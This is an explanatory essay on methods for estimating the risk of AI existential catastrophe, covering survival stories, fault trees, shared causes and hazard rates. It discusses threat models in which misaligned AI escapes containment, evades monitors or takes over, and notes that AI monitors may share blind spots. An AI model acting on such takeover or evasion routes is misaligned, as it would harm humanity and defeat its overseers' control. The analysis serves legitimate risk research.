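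Some critics disputed the probabilities the article presents as plausible. Rory Svarc argued in *Defending Alignment* (2025) that Cappelen and colleagues had not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. If the fan of a ban became convinced that alignment had an 80% chance of success instead of 20%, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall from 48% to 12%. In their replies to critics (2025), Cappelen and colleagues defended several of their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

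Cappelen and colleagues assume that humanity will be destroyed and ask what could prevent it, reversing the usual starting point in debates about AI risk. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomed this change. It makes optimists explain which survival story they are relying on, but it doesn't make destruction more likely, and pessimists still have to explain why each story would fail.

### The stories nobody thought of

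The calculation is correct only if the four stories cover every way of surviving. Leonard Dung argued in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that they may not, and that the method therefore tends to overstate the risk. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned and beyond human control. None can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there for much the same reason that no person has yet destroyed it: nobody is powerful enough alone, and large groups of people who want to kill everyone else are hard to organise.

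Cappelen and colleagues count this as an unusual kind of oversight. But they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's example people might do neither. He argues that the label matters less than whether a forecaster thought of such a world when estimating how likely oversight is to succeed. If she didn't, her estimate of the risk will be too high, even if "oversight" technically includes that world.

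Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would make the list logically complete. Dung doesn't think it would solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it.

He recommends estimating the risk twice, once by listing the ways humanity could survive and once by listing the ways AI could destroy it. The first list is likely to miss some, which makes the estimated risk too high, so it gives an upper bound. The second is also likely to miss some, which makes the estimate too low, so it gives a lower bound. The true risk should be somewhere between them.

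Suppose a forecaster estimates a 4% chance of catastrophe through an AI takeover and a 3% chance of catastrophe without one. Her lower bound is then 7%, and her survival stories give an upper bound of 25%. She then adds another survival story, Dung's balance between AI systems, and gives it a 20% chance of saving humanity if all the others fail. That lowers the upper bound to 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, so her range is now 7–20%. More catastrophe or survival scenarios would narrow it further. If her survival stories had given an upper bound of 5%, below her lower bound, at least one of her estimates would have to be wrong.

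This check is useful, but the bounds only account for forgotten scenarios. If the forecaster has overestimated the chance of takeover, the true risk could be below 7%. The true risk could also exceed the upper bound if she overestimates what a survival story would prevent. For example, a perfectly obedient AI system might help a terrorist kill everyone, so someone who considers only rogue AI when judging alignment could set the upper bound too low.

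Published estimates also can't be used in Dung's method without adjustment. For example, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate can't simply serve as a lower bound, because it covers the period up to 2070 and includes kinds of disempowerment that don't count as destruction in the survival stories.

### One event written four ways

The same event can be written with AND or with OR. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company releases a dangerous AI system, and a 25% chance that the emergency response fails if it does. Catastrophe requires both, so its probability is 10%. Now suppose that the response can fail in two ways. Either nobody notices the danger in time, which accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points, or people notice but can't stop the system, which accounts for the other 4. That gives four correct descriptions of the same situation:

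| Description | Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: the company releases the system and the response fails | AND | 40% × 25% | 10% |
| Catastrophe: nobody notices in time, or people notice but can't stop the system | OR | 6% + 4% | 10% |
| Survival: the company never releases the system, or it does and the response works | OR | 60% + 30% | 90% |
| Survival: people avoid the unnoticed disaster and also the noticed one | AND | 94% × 95.7% | 90% |

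The 95.7% is the chance of avoiding the noticed disaster, given that the unnoticed one hasn't happened. An optimist could truthfully say that catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and a pessimist could say that survival requires avoiding two different disasters. The risk is 10% under both descriptions, so we can't infer its size from whether it is called conjunctive or disjunctive.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, any of which would be enough, and then note that survival requires preventing all five. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that survival is unlikely. If each pathway had an independent 1% chance of happening, people would still have about a 95% chance of avoiding them all.

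Forecasters get different answers from the two forms mostly because they assign similar middling probabilities to the items on whichever list they are using. Someone who gives 70% to each of Soares's requirements and 50% to each survival story might conclude that the risk is above 80% from the first list and about 6% from the second. Those answers can't both be right, and she can't find out which guesses to change by choosing the form she prefers.

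Soares and the philosophers do disagree about one factual question, whether a single success would be enough. This is partly because they differ in how much they count as one success. In *AI Survival Stories*, "alignment succeeds" means that no extremely powerful AI system anywhere destroys humanity, because the systems' goals prevent it. That may require researchers to find a method that works, every company with such a system to use it, and the method to keep working as AI improves. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 34%. Someone who gave alignment a 50% chance without considering these steps may have been too generous.

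So Soares could be right that several things have to go right for alignment to save humanity, while the philosophers are right that alignment is only one way to survive.

### What makes one division better than another

A good division splits the problem into parts that people can judge from evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. For example, evidence that AI systems misbehave is not evidence that the damage would spread worldwide or that survivors could never recover. They also warn against multiplying the probabilities of the same steps for every route. Autonomy matters a great deal if an AI system is pursuing its own goals, but much less if a person is using it as a weapon. Gradual disempowerment may involve no disaster, so a calculation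 that requires one would give it a probability of zero.

A division should also be complete, or make clear what it leaves out. Critch and Tsimerman's is complete because it starts with a yes-or-no question about whether anyone or anything intended to kill. If so, the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system, and all unintended cases go into the fifth category. But the parts of a complete division can still be hard to estimate. "Unintended" covers everything from a software accident to economic collapse, which raises Dung's problem with "anything else" again.

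It also helps if the parts correspond to things people could change. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* divides the risk by AGI project. It gives a 35% chance that the first AGI is the kind of system that would want to take over if misaligned, a 25% chance that its developers then fail to align it, a 75% chance that it gets access to the outside world, and an 80% chance that it is powerful enough to succeed. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 5% from the first project. But people have to survive every later project as well, and the paper's overall estimate is about 25%.

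If each project carried a 5.25% risk, five or six independent projects would be enough to bring the total to 25%. More would probably be needed, because the author expects the projects' outcomes to be highly correlated and most of the conditions for disaster to become less likely as developers gain experience. The numbers are guesses, but splitting the risk by project shows why the number of organisations that can build AGI could matter. Neither Carlsmith's steps nor the survival stories make this obvious.

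The survival stories have their own practical use because they sometimes favour different policies. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed, and research continues. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time. The philosophers suggest preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since the harm is certain and the ban is not. Someone who expects oversight to save humanity would put more effort into preventing the accident.

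## How much do extra routes add when they share causes?

A forecaster might list five routes to an irreversible AI catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, gradual disempowerment, a seizure of power by a few people, misuse, and war. If she gives each route a 10% chance of happening this century, the overall risk could be anything from 10% to 50%. It depends on how often several routes would happen in the same future, which can't be worked out from the five figures alone.

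Both limits hold no matter how the routes affect each other:

chance of the likeliest route ≤ chance of at least one route ≤ sum of all the routes' chances.

The total chance of catastrophe is at least the chance of the most likely route, since that route alone would cause one, and at most the sum of all the routes' chances. The sum can be too high because it counts every future with a catastrophe at least once, and counts a future three times if three routes happen in it.

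### Four totals from the same five figures

| How the five routes are related | Chance of at least one | Average number that happen, when any does |
|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% | 5 |
| All need a condition with a 40% chance, and each has a 25% chance if it holds | 31% | 1.6 |
| They are independent | 41% | 1.2 |
| No two can happen together | 50% | 1 |

If five routes each have a 10% chance and always happen together, the total chance of catastrophe is still 10%, because the other four add nothing to the first. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one happening is about 41%. If no two can happen together, the chances add up to 50%.

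In the remaining case, none of the routes can happen unless some condition holds. Each route's 10% comes from multiplying the 40% chance of the condition by a 25% chance given the condition. The total is

0.4 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 31%.

In 60% of possible futures, the condition doesn't hold and people are safe from all five routes. In the other 40%, each route independently has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, so people have a 24% chance of avoiding all five. Because the catastrophes are concentrated in that 40%, fewer futures contain at least one than if the routes were fully independent.

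The table's last column measures this bunching. All four cases have the same average of half a route per future (5 × 10%), so

chance of at least one route = 0.5 / average number of routes when any happens.

The forecaster also has to decide what her 10% for each route means. If it is the chance that misuse will be the actual cause of human extinction, she should add her five figures, because people can only go extinct once and so the figures can't overlap. The 2020 survey of AI researchers asked for shares of this kind. If 10% is instead the chance that misuse would cause a catastrophe if nothing else did so first, the figures do overlap. Five independent routes then give a total of 41%, and each would be the actual cause about 8% of the time if all were equally likely to come first.

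Shared causes matter more as the list gets longer:

| Number of routes, each at 10% | Total if all need the same 40% condition | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 31% | 41% |
| 10 | 38% | 65% |
| 20 | 40% | 88% |

If every route requires the same condition, the total risk can't exceed the chance of that condition. Going from five routes to 20 then adds 9 percentage points, compared with 47 if the routes are independent. A long list of routes is therefore strong evidence of high risk only if the routes don't all depend on the same few things.

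### What the routes might share

The most obvious common cause is very capable AI, which all five routes probably need. But a shared condition links routes only to the extent that people are unsure whether it will hold. If very capable AI has a 90% chance of arriving, and each route has an 11% chance of leading to catastrophe given that it does, the chance that at least one does so is 40%, almost the same as for independent routes. If very capable AI has only a 20% chance of arriving, and each route has a 50% chance given that it does, the total is 19%. So anyone persuaded by Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 should look for other links between the routes.

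Whether alignment is hard is still very uncertain. Hard alignment makes takeover more likely but could make misuse less likely, because an AI system that doesn't reliably do what its user wants is less useful to a terrorist. Suppose hard and easy alignment are equally likely, and takeover has an 18% chance if alignment is hard and 2% if it is easy, with those chances reversed for misuse. The chance of at least one is then 19.6%, compared with 19% if the two routes were independent. Opposing effects barely change the total when each route is fairly unlikely. Assuming independence can make the total for all five routes at most 9 percentage points too low, but up to 31 points too high.

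Weak institutions are perhaps the best candidate for a cause that all the routes share. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that poor governance can increase exposure to misuse, uncontrolled AI systems, organisational mistakes and unsafe deployment all at once. Unlike the 40% condition, weak institutions don't have to be present for a route to lead to catastrophe. If each route has an 18% chance when institutions are weak and 2% when they are strong, and the two cases are equally likely, each route's overall chance is still 10%. The chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe is 36%, the average of 63% with weak institutions and 10% with strong ones.

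One precaution can also protect against several routes. In the example with the 40% condition, blocking one route completely would reduce the total from 31% to 27%. Halving the chance of the condition would reduce the total to 15%, even though every route would remain open. Quick detection of new viruses could work like this, because it would help against both a terrorist and an AI system that released a pathogen. In Chin's model of a sudden loss of control, most precautions come early, such as halting development when a system approaches dangerous levels of automated AI research. A halt at that point would also stop any other route that needed the same system.

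### Finding a new route, or renaming an old one

A new route adds only the catastrophes that the existing list would have missed:

increase in the total = P(the new route happens and none of the others does).

Suppose the forecaster discovers a sixth route, also with a 10% chance. If it needs the same 40% condition as the others, it adds about 2 percentage points to her total. If it is independent of that condition and the other routes, it adds about 7. A new route should therefore raise her estimate much more if it could lead to catastrophe even without the condition the others share.

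Splitting a known route into parts should not raise the total. If she divides takeover into takeover by one AI system and takeover by several acting together, the two probabilities have to add up to the original 10%, perhaps as 6% and 4%. If she instead gives each 10% and treats all six routes as independent, her total rises from 41% to 47% although she has learned nothing about AI. This is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which extra steps push an estimate down.

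Even the discovery of a real new route to catastrophe may not justify a higher total probability. A careful forecaster will already have set aside some probability for routes nobody has thought of, and the new route may account for part of it. She should raise her total if the discovery suggests that unknown routes are more numerous or more likely than she had assumed. Working out the details might also show that the new route requires something implausible.

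### How nuclear engineers combine routes

For decades, engineers have often used fault trees to work out how possible causes of disaster combine. They start with the outcome they want to avoid, called the top event, and work backwards through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

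The closest thing to a route in a fault tree is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one of them were removed. If the top event is a disaster that happens when C1 and C2 are both true, or when C3 is, the minimal cut sets are {C1, C2} and {C3}. The tree can then be written as an OR of minimal cut sets, each of which is an AND of basic events.

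The number of cut sets depends partly on how finely the engineers divide the causes. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) analyzes a fault tree for a pressure tank. The tree had 29 minimal cut sets, five with one event and 24 with two. Redefining each component's failure to cover failures of every type, instead of listing some types separately, reduced the total to 13, three with one event and ten with two. This didn't make the tank any safer, just as splitting takeover in two doesn't make the forecaster's world more dangerous.

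The size of a cut set usually matters more to engineers than the number of cut sets. If each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a cut set with one component has the same chance, one with two independent components has a 1 in a million chance, and one with three has a 1 in a billion chance. Engineers therefore look first for failures that could cause the disaster by themselves.

Analysts usually estimate the chance of the top event by adding up the chances of the cut sets. Vesely and colleagues say this is generally accurate to within 10% if the result is below 0.1, and that any error slightly overstates the risk. For five independent routes at 0.1% each, the sum is 0.5% and the true total is 0.499%. At 10% each, the sum is 50% and the true total is 41%. This method works for rare reactor failures but is too crude for many of the probabilities people give for AI.

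The more serious problem for nuclear safety is dependence between failures in the same cut set. Multiplying the chances of two failures gives a small number, but that number is the chance of both happening only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components at once. For example, an operator might set all the sensors wrongly, or a broken steam line might knock out every instrument in a control panel.

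Vesely and colleagues recommend labelling each component with everything it might share with others, including its manufacturer, location, maintenance and sensitivity to earthquakes. Engineers can then search for cut sets whose components all have the same label. Deciding which of these are real dangers takes longer and relies on past failures, further calculation and judgement. They warn that if no single failure can cause the disaster, a calculation that assumes independence may greatly understate the risk. Such a calculation can still help compare designs, but its result is not a reliable absolute probability.

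Today's nuclear analysts estimate these links from records of past failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the main method. For a pair of components,

alpha factor = failure events that disabled both / all failure events.

The alpha factor for one type of pump failing to start is about 1%. Suppose each pump in a pair fails once in every 1,000 attempts. Both would fail about once in a million attempts if the failures were independent, but about 20 times in a million with an alpha factor of 1%. For these pumps, the alpha factor rises to about 3.5% when something in the environment causes the failure.

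The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise reports that when a lapse at a plant could have affected every backup component, the increased chance of a common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk. But even this field has less and less data to estimate from. Common-cause events in the US database fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues expect estimates to become increasingly difficult, and nobody has a comparable record for irreversible AI catastrophes.

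### Shared failures can also raise the total

In the earlier calculations, shared causes lowered the total because each route's chance stayed at 10%. But if the forecaster got that 10% by multiplying the chances that several safeguards fail, ignoring shared causes could make her estimate too low.

Suppose each route begins with a dangerous event that has a 40% chance of happening. The event leads to catastrophe only if two safeguards both fail, and each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. If everything is independent, each route has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 41%.

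Now suppose that safeguards fail only when institutions are weak, which is 50% likely, and that they then all fail together. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing, but the second safeguard on each route no longer gives any extra protection. The chance of each route doubles to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the total becomes

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%.

Five independent routes at 20% each would give a combined probability of 67%. The actual figure is lower because the routes tend to occur together, but it is still higher than the original 41% because the shared weakness makes every route more likely.

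| | Each route | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards fail independently | 10% | 41% |
| All safeguards fail together when institutions are weak | 20% | 46% |

Shared causes can therefore raise or lower a forecaster's total, depending on how she arrived at her figure for each route. If her 10% for each route already allows for safeguards failing together, treating the routes as independent will probably make her total too high. If she got the 10% by multiplying the separate safeguards' chances of failure, her total may be too low.

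Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on, because several may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. This matters for Boaz Barak's suggestion that AI systems should monitor each other. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may have the same blind spots, so adding more copies might provide little extra protection.

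### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI. Their top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained enough power to dominate the world. It requires all six of these conditions:

- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed AI" that is able to start this process.
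- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

OR gates below these conditions show alternatives. The seed AI could have general intelligence, or it could be worse than people at most things but unusually good at AI research. It could also be partly modelled on the brain or be a complete digital copy of one. A digital copy has its own AND gate, because people would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and then run it. Several branches end in a box marked "other" for possibilities nobody has named.

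The tree has 30 boxes just for ways that attempts to give the AI safe goals could go wrong. None of them is a complete route to catastrophe, because the other five conditions must also hold. If there were a 40% chance that AI could become superintelligent by improving itself, adding boxes under the other conditions could not raise the tree's total probability of catastrophe above 40%.

The whole tree also covers only takeover, one of the forecaster's five routes. Barrett and Baum leave out catastrophes that don't involve superintelligence. They also assume, without endorsing the view, that people losing control of their future would not in itself be a catastrophe. They therefore wouldn't count an AI system that ruled permanently but harmed nobody, although many people would call that an existential catastrophe.

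The model's most unusual feature is a gate labelled "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of measure developers could take to make an AI system's goals safe before it starts improving itself: giving it safe goals, making sure those goals stay the same as it improves, keeping it open to correction, and an "other" category. The gate is an AND if any one of these is enough to keep the goals safe, and an OR if all four are necessary. The choice matters a lot, as it does in the disagreement between Soares and the philosophers. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, this part of the defence fails 6% of the time with an AND gate and 94% of the time with an OR gate.

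Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate a probability instead of choosing one. If the two gates are equally likely, the chance of failure is 50%. But the actual chance is probably close to one extreme or the other, so learning which gate is right would be far more useful than refining the four 50% estimates.

Their account of containment shows how easy it is to confuse AND and OR gates. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence. But they explain this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, containment has a 75% chance of failing with OR and a 25% chance with AND. The explanation makes more sense, because an AI system that became superintelligent but remained contained would not have gained power over the world.

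The model also includes precautions, such as review boards that could stop dangerous research on any kind of seed AI. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to each kind because their effect might differ between kinds. A board might easily spot a large project to build a brain-like AI but have little power over AI that emerges from existing networks. Because the boards guard against every kind, several branches would become more dangerous at once if a government abolished its boards or companies learned to mislead them.

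Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They saw careful estimation as an important next step.

Fault trees may not suit AI at all. Barrett (a different Barrett), Bruvere and colleagues argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that traditional methods work best when accidents come from broken components and the system doesn't learn or change its abilities. They prefer a method that looks for failures in how people, organisations and machines control one another, because AI systems can cause harm even when every component works as its designers intended.

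This objection is strongest for gradual disempowerment, where companies and governments might adopt AI that works perfectly. It doesn't rule out fault trees, since their boxes can describe social conditions as well as broken parts. Barrett and Baum's boxes already include conditions such as whether superintelligence is possible. But someone who fills in the tree by asking only what could break will miss part of the risk. The proposed alternative doesn't solve the problem of combining routes either. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method applies to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

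### What nobody can quantify yet

Ten years after Barrett and Baum's model, the numbers it lacked are still unavailable. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what holds back the modelling of AI risk, concentrating on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. They report that most current models assume their quantities are independent, usually without good reason. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping that software avoid detection.

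These links are hard to measure because their number grows quickly as quantities are added. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n quantities, so five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the links can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats the purpose.

Even the probabilities of every route and every pair of routes are not enough to work out the chance that at least one happens. In the five-route example with the 40% condition, each route has a 10% chance, and any two have a 2.5% chance of both happening (0.4 × 0.25²). Those probabilities would be the same if all five happened together 2.5% of the time and each happened alone 7.5% of the time. But the chance of at least one would then be 40% (2.5% + 5 × 7.5%) instead of 31%. To describe five routes completely, the forecaster would need a probability for each of the 32 possible combinations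 of routes happening or not.

Models may also leave out entire routes, as Dung warned about lists of catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues therefore think that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. They add that loss of control is especially hard to cover because it has no historical precedents. Leaving out routes makes the total too low, and treating related routes as independent can make it too high, but these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

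Researchers also disagree about which kind of model to use. One option is a fault tree, and another is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. If two teams choose different kinds of model for the same danger, comparing their results is itself a research problem. Neither team can check its total against reality, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Experiments can test individual parts of a model, such as how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, but not how often several routes would occur together.

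For similar reasons, Sienicki and Sienicki don't calculate a total. In their October 2026 analysis, they describe four ways that AI could lead to catastrophe: misaligned AI systems, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. They call these "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent" because, for example, competition could weaken safeguards and misuse could involve AI systems that act by themselves. They include a function that combines the four but don't specify its form. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and the scores in their model are not probabilities.

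What they do provide is a way of adding up existential risk that needs no assumption of independence:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe).

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-scale disaster that people might survive and recover from. If such a disaster has a 20% chance, and a quarter of these disasters end in permanent loss, the chance of permanent loss through disaster is 5%. If there is also a 4% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any such disaster, the total is 9%. The two chances can be added because only one of these outcomes can happen, even if weak institutions make both more likely. The probabilities have to be estimated separately, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery may need the same resources.

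Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured building and comparing several models over looking for a single correct one. Models that give different totals may still show that the same precautions would help most. Suppose one team thinks the five routes share a condition with a 40% chance, while another gives that condition an 80% chance and each route a 12.5% chance if the condition holds. The teams' totals are 31% and 39%. Blocking one route would reduce these to 27% and 33%, but halving the chance of the condition would reduce them to 15% and 19%. If the two precautions cost the same, both teams should work on the shared condition.

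## Do more routes bring the date forward?

When several routes could each lead to an irreversible catastrophe, the catastrophe happens on the earliest of their dates. Suppose a war would destroy civilisation in 2041 and misaligned AI would take over in 2048, if nothing else came first. The catastrophe then comes in 2041. Adding a third route with a date of 2060 makes no difference, but adding one with a date of 2035 brings the catastrophe forward by six years. As long as a new route doesn't delay or prevent the others, it can only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged.

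Forecasters can combine these uncertain dates by using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

### Adding hazard rates

In the simplest model, the hazard rate never changes. Radioactive atoms behave like this, since an atom's age has no effect on its chance of decaying in the next minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI agents, which fail more often on longer tasks. If the hazard rate is h per year,

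chance of catastrophe within t years = 1 − e^(−ht),

where e is about 2.718. The median wait, after which the chance reaches 50%, is about 0.693/h years.

Independent hazards add up. The chance of escaping two routes for t years is the chance of escaping one multiplied by the chance of escaping the other:

e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t).

Two independent routes at 2% a year are therefore as dangerous as a single route at 4%.

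| Routes, each at 2% a year | Combined hazard rate | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35 years | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 17 years | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 7 years | 63% |
| 10 | 20% | 3.5 years | 86% |

Going from one route to five shortens the median wait by 28 years, but the next five shorten it by only 3.5. Unlikely routes make little difference once the list contains likelier ones. For example, adding a route with a 0.5% chance a year to the five in the table reduces the median wait from 6.9 years to 6.6.

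The risk becomes serious well before the median. It reaches 20% after 11 years with one route and just over two years with five, about a third of the median wait in each case.

These hazard rates are invented, and they are much higher than many experts would accept. The LEAP experts' overall figures amount to less than 0.1 percentage points a year. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the median wait would be about 700 years, so extra routes would affect the probability of a catastrophe this century but would be little help in estimating a likely date.

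### Routes that need the same milestone

The table assumes that every route is open today. But most of the proposed routes need more capable AI than exists now, so their hazard rates should be close to zero until AI reaches some milestone. Suppose that happens in exactly eight years, and each route then has a hazard rate of 2% a year.

| Routes | Median wait if the danger starts now | Median wait if it starts in eight years | Ten-year chance if it starts now | Ten-year chance if it starts in eight years |
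|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 years | 43 years | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 7 years | 15 years | 63% | 18% |
| 20 | 2 years | 10 years | 98% | 55% |

Extra routes shorten only the wait after the milestone, so even a thousand of them couldn't bring the catastrophe forward to year seven. The longer the list of routes, the more the date depends on when the milestone is reached. With 20 routes, doubling the list would bring the median date forward by less than a year, while reaching the milestone three years sooner would bring it forward by three. A forecaster with a long list should therefore pay more attention to changes in milestone forecasts than to newly discovered routes.

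A route that doesn't need the milestone is an exception. For instance, today's AI might already be able to help someone make a biological weapon. If such a route has a hazard rate of 1% a year from now on, there is an 8% chance that it leads to catastrophe before any of the others can begin. One such route adds more to the risk in the next few years than any number of routes that need the milestone.

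### When the world might be safe

A constant hazard rate makes catastrophe certain if people wait long enough. But a forecaster may be unsure whether there is any danger at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is safe, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easy, and a 50% chance that it has a hazard rate of 10% a year. The chance of catastrophe within ten years is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 32%,

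and the total never passes 50%, however long people wait.

The forecaster's hazard rate starts at 5% a year, the average of 0% and 10%. It then falls, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the world is safe.

| Years survived | Chance that the world is dangerous | Hazard rate from then on | Chance of catastrophe by then, as estimated at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
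| 10 | 27% | 2.7% | 32% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.2% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.07% | Just under 50% |

Neither kind of world changes during those 50 years. The forecaster only learns which kind people probably live in. A constant 5% annual risk would instead give a 92% chance of catastrophe within 50 years.

Now suppose the forecaster discovers more routes that exist only in the dangerous world and double its hazard rate to 20%. The ten-year chance of catastrophe rises from 32% to 43%, but the long-run chance stays at 50%. If a catastrophe happens, the median wait falls from 7 years to 3.5.

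Survival is evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Getting through 2026 without an AI takeover is some evidence about the danger from that year's AI systems, but little about the danger from a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### When the danger ends

People might also make AI safe, which would end the danger for good. If five routes have a combined hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 26% when the dangerous period lasts three years, 63% when it lasts ten and 95% when it lasts 30. Halving the length of the period reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard rate.

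The date when AI becomes safe is uncertain too, and it can have a rate of its own. If catastrophe arrives at a constant rate h and lasting safety at a constant rate s, then

chance that catastrophe comes first = h / (h + s).

If one route leads to catastrophe at a rate of 2% a year, and people make AI safe at a rate of 10% a year, the chance that catastrophe comes first is 2/12, or 17%. With five such routes, it is 10/20, or 50%. Doubling the rate for safety would lower that to 33%. More routes make catastrophe likelier in this example because each one adds another way for it to happen before AI is made safe.

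### One project or many

This difference between one moment and a long period is central to the essay that divides AI risk by AGI project. Its estimates are about 5% for the first project and about 25% overall. The first project ends in catastrophe only if all four of the essay's conditions hold. Even with much more pessimistic probabilities for these conditions (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%), the risk is about 45%, so people would still probably survive the first AGI.

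Over a long period, however, at least one of the conditions has to fail for each AGI that anyone builds. The author used to think a single pivotal project would decide everything, but came to expect a series of gradually improving systems.

The total then depends on how quickly the risk per project falls as developers gain experience. AGIs that they have already aligned might help by improving alignment and monitoring, or by fighting off misaligned systems. The essay gives no rate of decline, but its 5.25% for the first project can be combined with several possible rates:

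| Risk of each project compared with the one before | Total after ten projects | Total if projects never stop |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 42% | 100% |
| 20% lower | 21% | 23% |
| 50% lower | 10% | 10% |

If the risk falls by about 20% with each project, the result is roughly the author's overall estimate. If it stopped falling at any level above zero, however low, catastrophe would eventually become certain.

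A company that aligns the first AGI will have experience and a trustworthy system to help with the next one. The author therefore expects most of the danger to come from other developers, some of them much less careful, and from methods that work at first but fail on more powerful systems. The author recommends limiting how widely the technology spreads.

Competitors can also change each other's hazard rates. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technology, because these affect how developers balance speed against safety. A new competitor could add a hazard of its own and also push existing companies to hurry. But in a world like the one Leonard Dung describes, where many AI systems keep each other in check, a new competitor might lower the risk.

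The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives a worked example of adding hazards across companies. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulators could reduce that chance to about 40% by capping the risk from each of three companies at an average of roughly 1% a month. Their combined hazard rate would be 3% a month, which gives a 42% chance over 18 months.

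If the cap slowed development enough to make the period last 30 months, the same average would allow a 59% chance. A monthly cap therefore doesn't limit the total chance unless something also limits the number of months. Whoever enforces the cap also has to decide what counts as an irreversible takeover. The AI Futures Project thinks a late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments have lost the power to intervene. It prefers earlier markers, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data centre, though these are vaguer and harder to agree on.

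### How the horizon and effort change an estimate

In 2023 Paul Christiano published a set of estimates that separates several of these questions. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build eventually does | 7% |
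| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dictatorship | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

Christiano defined the outcomes so that they don't overlap, which means their probabilities can be added. He estimated a 15% chance of takeover by AI that humans build, a 22% chance of takeover by any AI, and a 46% chance of any irreversible failure within ten years of powerful AI. More than half of the 46% comes from routes other than takeover.

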